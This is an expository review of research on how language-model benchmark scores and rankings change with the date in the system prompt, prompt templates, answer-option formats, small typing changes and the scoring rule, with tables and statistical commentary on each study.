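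Models also differ in how they treat text the provider adds to the prompt when it conflicts with the tester's instructions. In the OpenAI developer forum thread *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations*, a developer reported telling four models to act as if the date were February 6, 2026. GPT-5.2 and two Gemini models gave that date. GPT-5 mini gave February 12, the date in OpenAI's added text, with the explanation that the system message took priority. The developer was testing an agent that schedules appointments, so the conflict could lower GPT-5 mini's score for reasons unrelated to its scheduling ability.

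### One year of dates

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured how much a date alone can change a score. They gave nine open models the system prompt "Current date:" followed by a date, and ran every test once for each day of 2024. Nothing else changed, and repeated runs with the same date gave identical outputs. They also used a language model to check all the questions, and it found none whose answer depended on the date.

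| Test | Average difference between worst and best date, points | Largest difference for any model |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 2.3 | 3.5 |
| GPQA | 3.8 | 6.1 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 7.8 | 14.4 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 4.8 | 7.3 |

The differences average 2.5 points on the first three tests, which are multiple-choice. On the sixth dataset, which covers translation from English, they reached 2.84 points on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation. Larger models did not reliably show smaller differences. GPT-OSS 120B, the largest of the nine, had the largest difference on four of the five tests in the table.

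The order of the models changed too. With the date June 26, 2024 in the prompt, Qwen3-Next came first on MMLU and GPT-OSS 120B second. With June 27, they swapped places, and Llama 3.1 70B rose from fifth to third. The top two were also close without a date, when GPT-OSS scored 83.3% and Qwen3-Next 82.6%.

The researchers also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1 on seven consecutive days in December 2025. OpenAI adds the date on its server, so they left the system prompt empty and let the real date change. Scores varied most on GPQA, by 4 points, or about 8 of its 198 questions. Each test gave the same score when repeated on the same day, so randomness within a day probably doesn't explain the variation. But OpenAI may have changed other hidden text or its software during the week, and the experiment can't separate the effects of those changes from the effect of the date.

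### What the differences amount to

The table gives the difference between the best and worst of about 365 dates, which grows with the number of dates tried. For normally distributed scores, this range would be about five times the average difference between two randomly chosen days. Llama 3.1 8B's MMLU scores had a standard deviation of about 0.5 points, which implies a typical difference of 0.6 points between two days, compared with 2.1 between its best and worst. If these ratios hold on GSM8K, the average range of 7.8 points corresponds to a difference of roughly 1.5 to 2 points between two typical days.

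The GSM8K test also seems to have been small. Eight of the nine models' differences are multiples of 1/132, to the two decimals given, as they would be if the test had 132 questions, about a tenth of GSM8K's 1,319. Most of the MMLU differences similarly fit 285 questions, or five for each of its 57 subjects. These sizes are an inference, because the paper's appendix lists only the full sizes of the datasets. If the inference is right, the largest difference on GSM8K, 14.4 points, comes from about 19 questions.

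GSM8K also differs from the multiple-choice tests in using random sampling. On multiple choice, the researchers compared the probabilities of the answer letters, which involves no randomness, so the date must have caused the changes. On GSM8K and HumanEval, the models sampled their answers with a fixed seed, which makes the random choices repeatable. A new date slightly alters the probabilities, so the same seed can produce a different solution. A new seed with the old date might change the score just as much, but the paper doesn't report that test.

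Chance alone could produce a large range. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of solving each of 132 problems on each attempt. Over 365 attempts at the whole test, its best and worst scores would differ by about 15 points even with no date in the prompt. Real models vary less than this because they solve many problems every time. Even so, the larger differences on GSM8K are only weak evidence that dates matter more in mathematics. The same doubt applies to the finding that chain of thought made Llama 3.1 8B more sensitive to the date on MMLU. In tests without sampling, adding five demonstrations reduced the average difference on multiple-choice questions only slightly, from 2.5 points to 2.3.

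No date was consistently better. Across the 27 combinations of a model and a multiple-choice test, the median correlation between accuracy and the time of year was 0.02. Some combinations had a trend, with correlations from −0.40 to 0.53, but the trends had no common direction. For two models on the same test, a given date moved both scores to the same side of their yearly averages 51% of the time, about what chance would produce. The date therefore acts as noise specific to each model and test, and running both models on the same day doesn't remove it.

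It mainly affects close calls. On MMLU, Llama 3.1 8B gave its chosen letter an average probability of 84% on questions where its answer never changed, and 42% on the others. Almost any small change to the prompt might tip such answers, and the researchers tested several other changes on this model. They measured each one's effect by the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the scores divided by their mean:

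| What changed | Settings | Variation in MMLU accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Every day of 2024 | 0.78 |
| Wording of the system instruction | 6 | 0.78 |
| Order of the answer options | 5 | 0.75 |
| Batch size (questions processed at once) | 8 | 0.61 |
| Numerical precision | 3 | 0.52 |
| Type of graphics processor | 3 | 0.48 |

The standard deviation, unlike the range, doesn't systematically grow with the number of settings, but it is imprecise when calculated from three to eight values. The gap between 0.78% and 0.61% is also only about a tenth of a point of accuracy. The table supports the claim that the date matters about as much as batch size, precision or hardware, but not the paper's stronger claim that it matters more.

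The six instructions ranged from an empty system prompt to one that described the model as an expert in multiple-choice questions. On this test, changing the instruction affected the results no more than changing the date did. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend removing the date from the template where possible, and otherwise fixing it and reporting it. Fixing and reporting the date makes a result reproducible, but the chosen date may still favor one model by chance.

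### When the system prompt changes the task

System prompts can have much larger effects if they switch a behavior on or off. *OpenThoughts* (2025) tested an 8-billion-parameter model from NVIDIA, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano, whose system prompt controls whether it reasons before answering:

| Score, % | "Reasoning on" | "Reasoning off" | No system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 61.3 | 4.0 | 70.0 |
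| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 89.0 | 48.8 | 88.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 55.9 | 34.7 | 23.2 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 68.4 | 67.1 | 67.2 |

On AIME, a rival that steadily scored 30% would beat this model or lose to it by a wide margin depending on one line of text. Removing the system prompt left the model's MATH-500 score intact but lowered its GPQA score to slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. The model evidently could still reason, so its GPQA score may have dropped because the scoring program couldn't read the format of its answers.

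Answer format explains a similar result in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026). Without a system prompt, almost none of the zero-shot answers followed the required format, and adding demonstrations raised accuracy. With a system prompt, nearly all answers followed the format even without demonstrations, and accuracy hardly depended on the number of demonstrations. A study of demonstrations could therefore find a large effect or almost none, depending on whether it used a system prompt.

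Removing a system prompt can also raise one model's score and lower another's. *One Battle After Another* (2025) tested how well models follow instructions over a long conversation, with and without a system prompt that explained the task. Without that prompt, Gemini 3 Pro lost about 9 points on the paper's robustness score and Llama 4 gained about 2. The difference between their scores therefore shifted by about 11 points, but this result comes from only 50 samples, and the simulated users' styles also varied at random.

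### Several system prompts, several models

Few experiments test several models' abilities under each of several substantive system prompts, and fewer report whether the models' ranking changed. The most informative is *An Empirical Study on the Effects of System Prompts in Instruction-Tuned Models* (Cheng and Mastropaolo, 2026), which gave four models 230 programming tasks in Java and 230 in Python and ran the resulting code against tests. The most basic of its five system prompts described the model as a skilled code generator. Each of the others added one rule to the prompt before it: follow the given function signature, handle invalid inputs, reason privately step by step, and cover edge cases.

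| Java tasks passed, % | Basic | + signature | + invalid inputs | + reasoning | + edge cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *No demonstrations* | | | | | |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | 32.6 | 35.7 | 27.4 | 27.0 | 26.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 32.6 | 36.5 | 35.7 | 36.1 | 35.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 37.4 | 37.4 | 41.7 | 42.6 | 39.6 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 39.6 | 42.2 | 37.8 | 40.4 | 40.0 |
| *Three fixed demonstrations* | | | | | |
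| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | 29.6 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 32.6 | 33.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 13.0 | 24.8 | 25.7 | 27.8 | 28.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 7.0 | 17.0 | 29.6 | 22.6 | 27.8 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 14.4 | 20.4 | 25.2 | 26.1 | 29.6 |

Without demonstrations, GPT-OSS 20B led under three of the system prompts and Qwen 32B led under the other two. The lead never exceeded 4.8 points, or 11 tasks, and the 95% margin is about 9 points without pairing, so this reversal could easily be luck. Most changes within a single model were not significant either. The clearest exception was the smallest model, whose score fell significantly under each of the three longest prompts. It tied with Qwen 7B under the basic prompt and trailed it by about 9 points under the last three. In Python, no system prompt had a significant effect on any model, and Qwen 32B came first under all five.

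With three fixed demonstrations, the system prompt matters much more in Java. Qwen 32B passes 7% of the tasks under the basic prompt and 30% when the prompt adds rules about signatures and invalid inputs, which moves it from last to first among the three larger models. Its gain is 11.7 points larger than GPT-OSS 20B's, give or take about 10 points, so the two models seem to respond differently to the added rules. Qwen's final lead of 4.3 points could be due to chance, so the change in ranking is unconfirmed.

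Changing the number of demonstrations reversed the models' ranking more clearly than changing the system prompt did. Under the prompt that asks for private reasoning, Qwen 32B leads Qwen 1.5B by 15.7 points without demonstrations and trails it by 10 with three. Both gaps exceed their margins of 8 to 9 points, although this pair was found by searching through many combinations. Cheng and Mastropaolo suggest that the fixed demonstrations mislead the larger models and that detailed rules partly correct this. They also tried demonstrations chosen to resemble each task. Qwen 32B scored higher with these than with the fixed ones under all five system prompts, but never higher than its best score without demonstrations.

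### Roles, length and format

Other studies test the kinds of instruction that system prompts often contain, though not always in the system prompt itself. In *Principled Personas*, Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested roles such as "You are an expert in math" with nine models on 27 tasks. Expert roles usually helped or made no significant difference. Irrelevant details, such as a name or a favorite color, lowered accuracy by almost 30 points in the worst case. That figure comes from the worst of several names or colors, so it exaggerates the usual effect, but a separate analysis of average effects also found a significant loss.

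The paper reports that the effects were generally similar across models, especially within a family. For example, expert roles helped or did no harm in history for every model, and did not help any of them in physics. The paper doesn't report whether the order of the models changed, but shared effects are less likely to change it than effects that differ by model.

*Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (Hakim, 2026) reports that requiring brief answers reversed the ranking of small and large models on 13 GSM8K problems and 11 science problems from MMLU. Small models led by 13.1 and 27.3 points under the ordinary prompt, and large models led by 7.7 and 15.9 points when the prompt required brief answers. However, Hakim had selected these problems because small models did better on them under the ordinary prompt. Large models usually do better, so almost any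 change that altered their answers would be expected to move the results back in their favor. With so few problems, selected this way, the results don't show that a length instruction would reverse the ranking on either full benchmark.

*MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for German public administration, avoided this kind of selection. It had 15 models summarize 850 EU legal documents under three prompts: a one-line instruction, a version with a role and context, and one that required four named sections. The paper's appendix lists these as user prompts, so the experiment provides evidence about the content of instructions, not about the system prompt itself.

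Scores rose slightly as the prompts became more specific. The median model's score varied by 0.034 across prompts, while the best and worst models were 0.242 apart. The average Kendall's tau between rankings was 0.68, so about 17 of the 105 pairs of models changed order from one prompt to another. Some models moved as many as seven places, mostly in the middle of the table, where a score change of 0.01 to 0.02 was enough to shift a model several places. The strongest and weakest groups stayed apart under all three prompts.

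System prompts can matter more when the task depends on how cautious a model is. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (Litvak, 2026) tested 11 models as email-security agents under 10 system prompts and found that changing the prompt could alter a single model's results more than switching models did under many of the prompts. By contrast, *PersistBench* (2026), which tests whether models misuse remembered facts about a user, found no systematic difference between system prompts modeled on those of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The comparison used only 50 samples, so it could have missed small effects. All three prompts were also written for general-purpose assistants, and none set a different threshold for the decision being tested.

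## Surveys of many configurations

A single experiment can show that changing the prompt reverses a ranking, but to estimate how often this happens, researchers have to test the same models in many configurations. The estimate depends on what they vary, because a new scoring rule can change a ranking much more than a reworded instruction. Four recent surveys varied different things and found that rankings changed by very different amounts.

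### Twelve models in 26 configurations

Parupudi ran the most systematic of these surveys in August 2026. It covers 12 open-weight models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families. The 3,679 four-option questions come from MMLU, ARC, HellaSwag and TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. In 24 of the 26 configurations, which combine four prompt templates with six orders of the options, the model writes an answer of at most eight tokens. The other two use cloze scoring with slightly different wording. None of the configurations includes demonstrations. The baseline ranking comes from a reference configuration that labels the options with letters and keeps their original order.

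The highest-ranked model in the reference configuration, gemma4-31b, also varies the most. It scores 88.6% in its best configuration and 30.6% in its worst, where guessing would give 25%. The winner depends mainly on the template:

| Template ends with | Labels | Winner | Winning score, % | Lead, in questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Answer with the letter only:" | A. | gemma4-31b in all 6 orders | 87.3–88.6 | 158–206 |
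| "The correct option is" | (A) | gemma4-31b in all 6 | 81.5–82.5 | 187–240 |
| "Your choice:" | A) | gemma4-31b in 4, qwen3-14b in 2 | 74.2–75.4 | 7–27 |
| "Answer (1-4):" | 1. | qwen3-14b in all 6 | 60.1–62.8 | 91–292 |
| "Answer:" (two cloze versions) | none | llama3.3-70b in 1, mixtral-8x7b in 1 | 60.5–61.0 | 1 and 3 |

Four models come first in at least one configuration, but llama3.3-70b leads by only one question and mixtral-8x7b by three, so these results are effectively ties. The third template also produces a tie, since its largest lead is 0.7 points. Changing from letters to digits, however, moves first place from gemma4-31b to qwen3-14b under every option order, and both models' leads are too large for chance to explain.

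Parupudi describes the first and fourth templates as a matched pair with different labels, but their last lines also differ. The letter template tells the model to give only the letter, while the digit template just shows the range of digits. In the original option order, switching from the letter template to the digit template lowers qwen3-14b from 79.9% to 62.7% and gemma4-31b from 88.0% to 60.2% or less. Numbering the options can't have removed that much of the models' knowledge of science and history. More likely, many outputs contained no digit within the first eight tokens, and the program marked them wrong. The published scores don't separate these outputs from wrong answers, so the grid can't show whether qwen3-14b scores higher than gemma4-31b with digit labels because it knows more or only because it is better at giving the answer in the required form.

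Across the whole table, Kendall's tau between the reference ranking and the others averages 0.42, so about 19 of the 66 model pairs change order on average. In the most extreme configuration, tau is −0.09, and slightly more pairs are reversed than preserved. Some models move much further than others. Mixtral-8x7b ranges from 1st to 11th place and gemma4-12b from 2nd to 12th, while qwen3-14b never falls below 7th.

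These averages depend on the choice of configurations and questions, so they are not the odds a tester would face in practice. Gemma4-31b wins 16 of the 26 configurations partly because three of the templates use letters and each appears in six configurations. A grid with more cloze versions would have given it fewer wins. In the reference configuration, the correct answer to every TruthfulQA question is listed first. Without that benchmark, the average tau is almost the same (0.41), but only three models ever rank first.

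The winner also changes more easily when there are fewer questions. When Parupudi drew random sets of 100 questions, an average of 5.1 models came first in at least one configuration. The average rose to 5.7 with the 100 questions that best separated strong models from weak ones, a selection method that designers of short benchmarks often use to save computing time. Most of the increase over the full set of questions comes from using only 100, and the selection method adds the remaining 0.6.

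### Do unstable questions decide the order?

The paper's boldest claim is that the order of neighbouring models in the reference ranking "is not in the data". Parupudi calls a question robust for a model if the model gets it right in all 26 configurations or wrong in all 26, and fragile otherwise. Neighbouring models were practically tied on questions that were robust for both, and fragile questions accounted for an average of 95.7% of the gap between neighbours.

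The percentage is less striking given that only 72 to 336 questions per pair of models, or 2% to 9% of the total, are robust for both. The ten pairs with any gap average 154 such questions, or 4.2%. If every question contributed equally to the gap, the fragile ones would account for 95.8% of it, almost exactly what the paper reports.

A second figure in the paper is stronger evidence. When Parupudi pools the ten pairs, so that large gaps count for more, the fragile share rises to 99.7%, compared with about 96% if the gaps were spread evenly across all questions. The ten gaps total roughly 1,230 questions. Robust questions contribute only 4 of these, but their proportional share would be about 50. Robust questions therefore separate neighbours less than other questions do.

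However, the definition makes this likely even when one model can answer many more questions than the other. Suppose model A can answer a question and model B can only guess. The question counts as robust for both only if B misses it 26 times in a row. A model guessing independently each time would do that on only about 1 question in 1,800. Otherwise, B's lucky guesses put the question in the fragile group, which removes evidence of A's advantage from the robust group. That leaves the robust group with questions that are easy for both models, or on which both consistently choose a wrong answer.

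The number of reversals is better evidence of instability, but some of them are between models that were nearly tied to begin with. Gemma4-12b and qwen3-14b, which started 0.1 points apart, change order in 21 of the 26 configurations, and llama3.1-8b and mixtral-8x7b, which started 1.3 points apart, do so in 19. With this many questions, the 95% margin of error for a gap is about 2 points if results are not paired by question, and 5 of the 11 gaps between models adjacent in the ranking are smaller than that.

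### Family and architecture in the grid

Three of the 12 models are mixtures of experts, and two of those have dense relatives in the grid. The table gives the difference between each model's best and worst score:

| Family | Dense models, points | Mixture of experts, points |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 41.6 (e4b), 52.6 (12b), 58.0 (31b) | 53.8 (26b-a4b) |
| Qwen3 | 35.6 (4b), 24.5 (14b), 42.2 (32b) | 32.1 (30b-a3b) |
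| Llama 3 | 21.3 (3b), 18.6 (8b), 31.1 (70b) | |
| Mixtral | | 18.5 (8x7b) |

Gemma and Qwen are the two families with both dense and mixture-of-experts models, and in each the mixture-of-experts model falls within the range of the dense ones. The two mixture-of-experts models differ by almost 22 points, but each is within about 3 points of its family's dense average. How much a model depends on the configuration is therefore more closely related to its family than to its design. Family includes the training data, the fine-tuning and the answering habits that result from them, and this grid doesn't show which of these matters.

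Part of the difference exists because a model that peaks at 88% can fall much further before it reaches the level of guessing than one that peaks at 61%, such as llama3.2-3b. That doesn't explain why gemma4-26b-a4b drops to 30% while llama3.3-70b never drops below 52%, since their peaks are nearly the same (84% and 83%).

### Small changes to the text

Real users make typing errors and paste in stray characters, usually without changing the meaning of their prompts. *Brittlebench*, a paper by researchers at Meta, made similar changes to questions from six multiple-choice benchmarks and compared scores before and after. A single change altered the ranking of the six open-weight models tested in 63% of cases.

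The 63% figure counts any change in the order, including a swap between two models with nearly equal scores. Six models have five pairs of neighbours, so if each pair swapped independently, an 18% chance per pair would be enough to produce that figure. Rank correlations better show the size of the changes. A single swap between neighbours gives a Spearman's rho of 0.94. Without demonstrations, splitting words or adding spaces around punctuation gave 0.87 to 0.91, while adding five quotation marks or line breaks at each end of the text gave only 0.63 to 0.67.

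The average losses in the zero-shot tests help explain the difference. For each model and type of alteration, the table shows the drop from the unaltered questions to the most harmful version:

| Largest drop, points | Changes to words and spacing | Characters added at the ends | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.5 |
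| Qwen3 8B | 8.5 | 16.5 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 9.3 | 7.2 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.1 | 10.5 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 0.0 |

Changes to words lower every model's score by a similar amount, so they largely preserve the ranking. Extra characters at the ends lower one open-weight model's score by 5 points and another's by 22, so their effect depends heavily on the model. On the unaltered questions, Qwen3 8B averages 78.5% and Qwen3 4B averages 75.7%. With the characters that harm it most, the 8B model falls to 62.0%. The 4B model averages at least 68.5% with every one of these additions, so it must be ahead by at least 6 points in that setting.

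The size of the losses also depends on how heavily the questions are altered. The typo setting gives every word a 50% chance of containing a typo, far more than most people would make. Even so, a GPT-5 judge found that only 5 of 2,400 altered questions had lost information needed for the answer. The scoring program read only answers inside a special tag, so some of the loss from stray characters may come from models that left out the tag.

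Demonstrations made the rankings steadier. In the few-shot tests, the lowest correlation rose to 0.73, and the highest reached 0.95 to 0.96. This fits the evidence that demonstrations show a model what form the answer should take, so a stray character has less effect. Even with demonstrations, the mildest alterations changed the order of the six models in about half of the benchmarks.

### Formats for questions about images

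*Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) tested seven vision-language models on five sets of questions about images, changing only the way the options appear. The 48 formats combined four kinds of label, four ways of punctuating the label and three ways of separating the options. The researchers rotated the options through the positions to control for order, and the models always chose the most probable next token.

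On A-OKVQA, a test of general knowledge, the model LLaVA-OV ranked second to last in one prompt format and first in another, with scores nearly 50 points apart. One format labeled the options in the style "(a)" and put each on its own line, while the other used "A." and separated the options with commas. Rosenthal and colleagues chose this pair as the worst case, so it doesn't show how much results usually change. In the full results, no model kept a stable rank on A-OKVQA or on MME-RealWorld-Lite, which covers several domains. On two other datasets, the same model stayed on top while those below it changed places. Rankings were steadiest on the fifth dataset, which uses high-resolution images.

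One cause is the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. Some tokenizers join an opening bracket to the letter after it, so the prompt contains the token "(A" but never "A" on its own. The model then has to answer with a token that doesn't appear among the options. Models with such tokenizers often did worse in the formats where this happened. Gemma 3's tokenizer always kept the label separate, and Gemma 3 varied least of the seven models.

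In Parupudi's grid, the Gemma 4 models varied most. The two surveys don't contradict each other, since they used different versions of Gemma and changed different things, but they are a reason not to call a family of models robust in general. A model whose score is unaffected by brackets may still lose most of that score when the scoring rule changes.

### How large the prompt effect is

Dalerci and colleagues found much smaller effects in their survey for German public administration. Across its three prompts, the typical model's score varied by about 14% of the gap between the best and worst models, and mainly the models in the middle of the ranking changed places.

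The same calculation for Parupudi's grid gives about 100%. The median model's scores vary by 34 points across the 26 configurations, and the best and worst models are 33 points apart in the reference configuration. Some of the difference between the two surveys comes from the number of configurations, since the expected range of 26 random draws is 2.3 times that of 3 draws. Adjusting for this would raise the German figure to about 33%, a third of the figure for Parupudi's grid. The rest of the difference probably reflects what the researchers changed. All three German prompts asked for a summary, which has no letter or digit that a program could fail to find.

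The scoring method also affected how stable the rankings were. Dalerci and colleagues averaged three measures of quality, which cancels some of the quirks of each. With BERTScore alone, which compares a summary's wording and meaning with a reference text, about 26 of the 105 pairs of models changed order between two prompts, compared with 17 for the average, and one model moved ten places.

The middle of this ranking was uncertain even without a change of prompt. In the full benchmark of 39 models, only 18% of neighbouring pairs were statistically distinguishable on summarization, and 5% on question answering. Removing the researchers' own datasets and leaving only the public ones moved 12 of the 39 models by five places or more on summarization. The choice of documents can therefore also reorder the middle of a ranking, even when the prompt is fixed.

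### Do stronger models depend less on the prompt?

In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) argue that prompt effects tend to fade on a given task as models get better at it, which could eventually remove the problem for that task. They ran nine models on 100 questions from each of six datasets, in 24 configurations that varied the wording, the demonstrations, the randomness of the output and stray characters. They defined robustness as the share of questions on which a model gave the same answer in all 24 configurations.

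Accuracy explained 92.4% of the variation in robustness across models and datasets. On IMDB, which asks whether a film review is positive, the models scored 95% to 97% and answered 81% to 94% of the questions consistently. They were much less consistent on hard datasets. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues conclude that a model becomes robust on a task once it has mastered it, and that researchers may have less need to study robustness as a separate property.

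The correlation is convincing evidence about tasks but weaker evidence about models, because the datasets range from film reviews to graduate-level science, and this range could produce most of the correlation by itself. Two models with similar accuracy on the same task can still differ in consistency. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b were one point apart in accuracy, but the larger model answered 78% of the questions consistently and the smaller one 56%, a gap of more than three standard errors.

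The researchers also compared their results with a baseline in which a model has the same chance of answering every question correctly, independently in each configuration. All the models were far more consistent than this baseline, but the comparison adds little, because the same would be true of any model that is more likely to answer some questions correctly than others.

The ranking of models can also change on a task they all do well. On IMDB, the nine models scored within about 2 points of one another, but each changed its answer to between 6 and 19 of the 100 questions. As a test becomes easy, prompt effects shrink, but so do the gaps between models, so a small interaction between model and prompt can still change the order.

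In Parupudi's grid, the stronger models generally varied more than the weaker ones, probably because the grid includes changes in how models must give their answers and how the program scores them. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues varied the prompt and the sampling, but only in ways that should leave the answer unchanged. Knowing a subject well helps a model understand a badly worded question, but it doesn't help much if the scoring program can't parse the answer.

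Larger or newer models don't reliably have steadier scores, even when the questions change only slightly. In *Brittlebench*, Claude Opus 4.5's score fell the least on average, but GPT-5's fell more than the scores of three of the six open-weight models. The comparison is uneven because the researchers ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and it scored 74.0% on the unaltered questions, below Qwen3 4B. Reasoning before answering reduced the losses only modestly. For Claude Opus 4.5, it cut the average loss from typos, missing words and extra spaces from 2.79 to 2.38 points.

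The newest evidence on strong models is *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google, 2026), which tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The questions come in families of four closely related versions. On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly, but they averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and related versions.

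Much of that fall is arithmetic, because a model that is right 97% of the time, independently on each try, gets four tries in a row right only 89% of the time. The result doesn't show that rewording a question makes it harder. The researchers varied the questions instead of the harness. They also kept only starting questions that at least one of five models had already missed, so the failure rates are higher than on ordinary easy questions. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers.

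The five best models were within 2 points of each other on a single try, but their consistency ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%. A consistency test can therefore separate models that look equal on a normal benchmark. Weaker models had much larger losses. One got at least one try right in nearly every family but was consistent in only 18.6% of them. Stronger models were more reliable on this test, but none was fully reliable.

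Developers can also train models to depend less on the prompt, but with limited success so far. *Prompt-Robust Language Models* (Sadrieh and Štefánik, 2026) compared several methods on four models with up to 8 billion parameters. After every method, the gap between the best and worst prompts was still 40% to 57% of performance. Training on many phrasings, with one phrasing in each batch of examples, mostly worked as well as more elaborate methods. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) found that no phrasing was simply better than the rest, and that 54% of the variation in a model's results on individual questions came from how the phrasing interacted with the question. A new method that resolves conflicts between the phrasings during training nearly halved this variation in the models whose weights were all trained.

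### Which comparisons stay the same

Two of the surveys report in how many configurations particular pairs of models changed order. The leads below come from the reference configuration for Parupudi's models and from the average over all formats for the models tested by Rosenthal and colleagues.

| Leading model and rival | Same family? | Lead, points | Order reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Parupudi* | | | |
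| qwen3-32b, qwen3-4b | Yes | 5.2 | 1 of 26 |
| gemma4-31b, llama3.3-70b | No | 4.8 | 8 of 26 |
| gemma4-e4b, llama3.1-8b | No | 5.8 | 8 of 26 |
| qwen3-4b, gemma4-e4b | No | 4.8 | 12 of 26 |
| mixtral-8x7b, llama3.2-3b | No | 8.2 | 0 of 26 |
| *Rosenthal and colleagues* | | | |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B, 7B | Yes | 3.1 | 7 of 48 |
| GPT-5.2 mini, nano | Yes | 10.4 | 0 of 48 |
| Gemma 3 27B, 4B | Yes | 10.7 | 0 of 48 |

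Among the four pairs with leads of about 5 points, the pair from a single family changed order once, and the other three changed order 8 to 12 times. Models from the same developer often share a tokenizer and much of their fine-tuning, so a change of format tends to help or hurt them together. A developer comparing two sizes of one model can therefore rely on the ranking more than a customer comparing two companies' models with the same gap. These are only a few pairs, however, and the Qwen3 8B and 4B models in *Brittlebench* show that two models from one family can also respond very differently.

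Models that led by 8 points or more stayed ahead in every configuration in the table. Changes that keep the same template and scoring rule are also fairly unlikely to change which model is ahead. In three of Parupudi's four templates with labelled options, none of the six option orders changed the winner, and paraphrasing lowered the scores of the open-weight models in *Brittlebench* by about a point at most.

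Changing the scoring rule can reverse even a large lead. Gemma4-31b leads mixtral-8x7b by 25 points in the reference configuration, but in the two cloze configurations mixtral-8x7b comes first and second, and gemma4-31b falls to ninth and tenth.

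## Studies of how answers are scored

A scoring rule that works under one prompt can score answers incorrectly under another, so a model's score can fall even if its answers are as good as before. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that such scoring errors account for much of the prompt sensitivity that other researchers have reported. If they are right, many ranking reversals come from the scoring rule rather than the models.

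### Twelve prompts, scored in two ways

Hua and colleagues gave seven models questions from six benchmarks, using 12 prompt templates for each benchmark. On the three multiple-choice benchmarks, the conventional scoring rule compared the probabilities of the options. The alternative was an LLM judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which received the question, the correct answer and the model's written answer, and decided whether the two answers matched. For each scoring method, the researchers ranked the models under every template and averaged Spearman's rho over all pairs of templates:

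| Average rho between templates | Conventional rule | LLM judge, same models | LLM judge, all seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| NarrativeQA (four models) | 0.59 | 0.87 | |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| SimpleQA | | | 0.81 |

The first two columns of the multiple-choice rows cover four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Under the conventional scoring rule, changing the option labels from letters to numbers completely reversed the models' ranking on ARC-Challenge. When the judge scored the answers, the ranking was nearly the same under every template.

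Gemma 2 9B is the clearest case of misreading. Under the conventional rule, its ARC-Challenge accuracy ranged from 25%, the level of guessing, to 90%, but the judge put it near 90% under all 12 templates. The paper gives the range under the judge as 0.17 and the standard deviation as 0.005. They can't both be right, because 12 scores with that standard deviation can't span more than 0.03. A range of 0.017 would fit, so 0.17 is probably a typo.

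The templates may explain how the conventional rule could fail so badly. Five of the 12 ask for a set phrase, such as "I have chosen option [choice]". A model that follows this instruction starts its answer with "I", so the probabilities of the letters at that point may be a poor guide to its choice. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, measured such a mismatch. Qwen3-14B scored between 75% and 77% on 1,000 MMLU questions in three suitable setups, but 21% when the program used a chat template and compared letter probabilities at the first position of the answer. The gap was 12.6 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 1.6 for Mistral 7B. An error that lowers one model's score by 56 points and another's by less than 2 can easily reverse their order.

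### What the judge leaves unexplained

On the multiple-choice benchmarks, switching to the judge changed both the scoring method and what was scored. The conventional rule used probabilities, while the judge scored text that the model had written, sometimes with an explanation. Some of the improvement may therefore come from letting the model write its answer. Measuring the effect of the judge alone requires scoring the same text with both methods.

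NarrativeQA and MATH come closer to this, since their conventional rules also scored written answers. On NarrativeQA, which asks about long stories, the rule counted shared words, so "Fifty years" got only half credit when the reference answer was "50 years". Switching to the LLM judge raised the average rho from 0.59 (0.40 in the paper's text) to 0.87. On MATH, the program simplified each expression and checked whether it equaled the correct one. Its rankings were already as stable as the judge's, so prompt sensitivity can be low without an LLM judge if the parser is good enough.

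Rankings still varied somewhat across templates when the judge scored the answers. On GPQA, the average rho for the four open models rose only to 0.50. It reached 0.90 when the three commercial models were included, probably because they were far enough ahead to keep their places. On ARC-Challenge, two of the open models averaged 82.6% and 83.5%, each with a standard deviation of about one point across templates. If those two swapped places under three of the 12 templates, that would produce the reported average rho of 0.92. On SimpleQA, the templates only added a sentence such as "Channel your inner detective" before the question, yet the rankings agreed less than on the other benchmarks with seven models.

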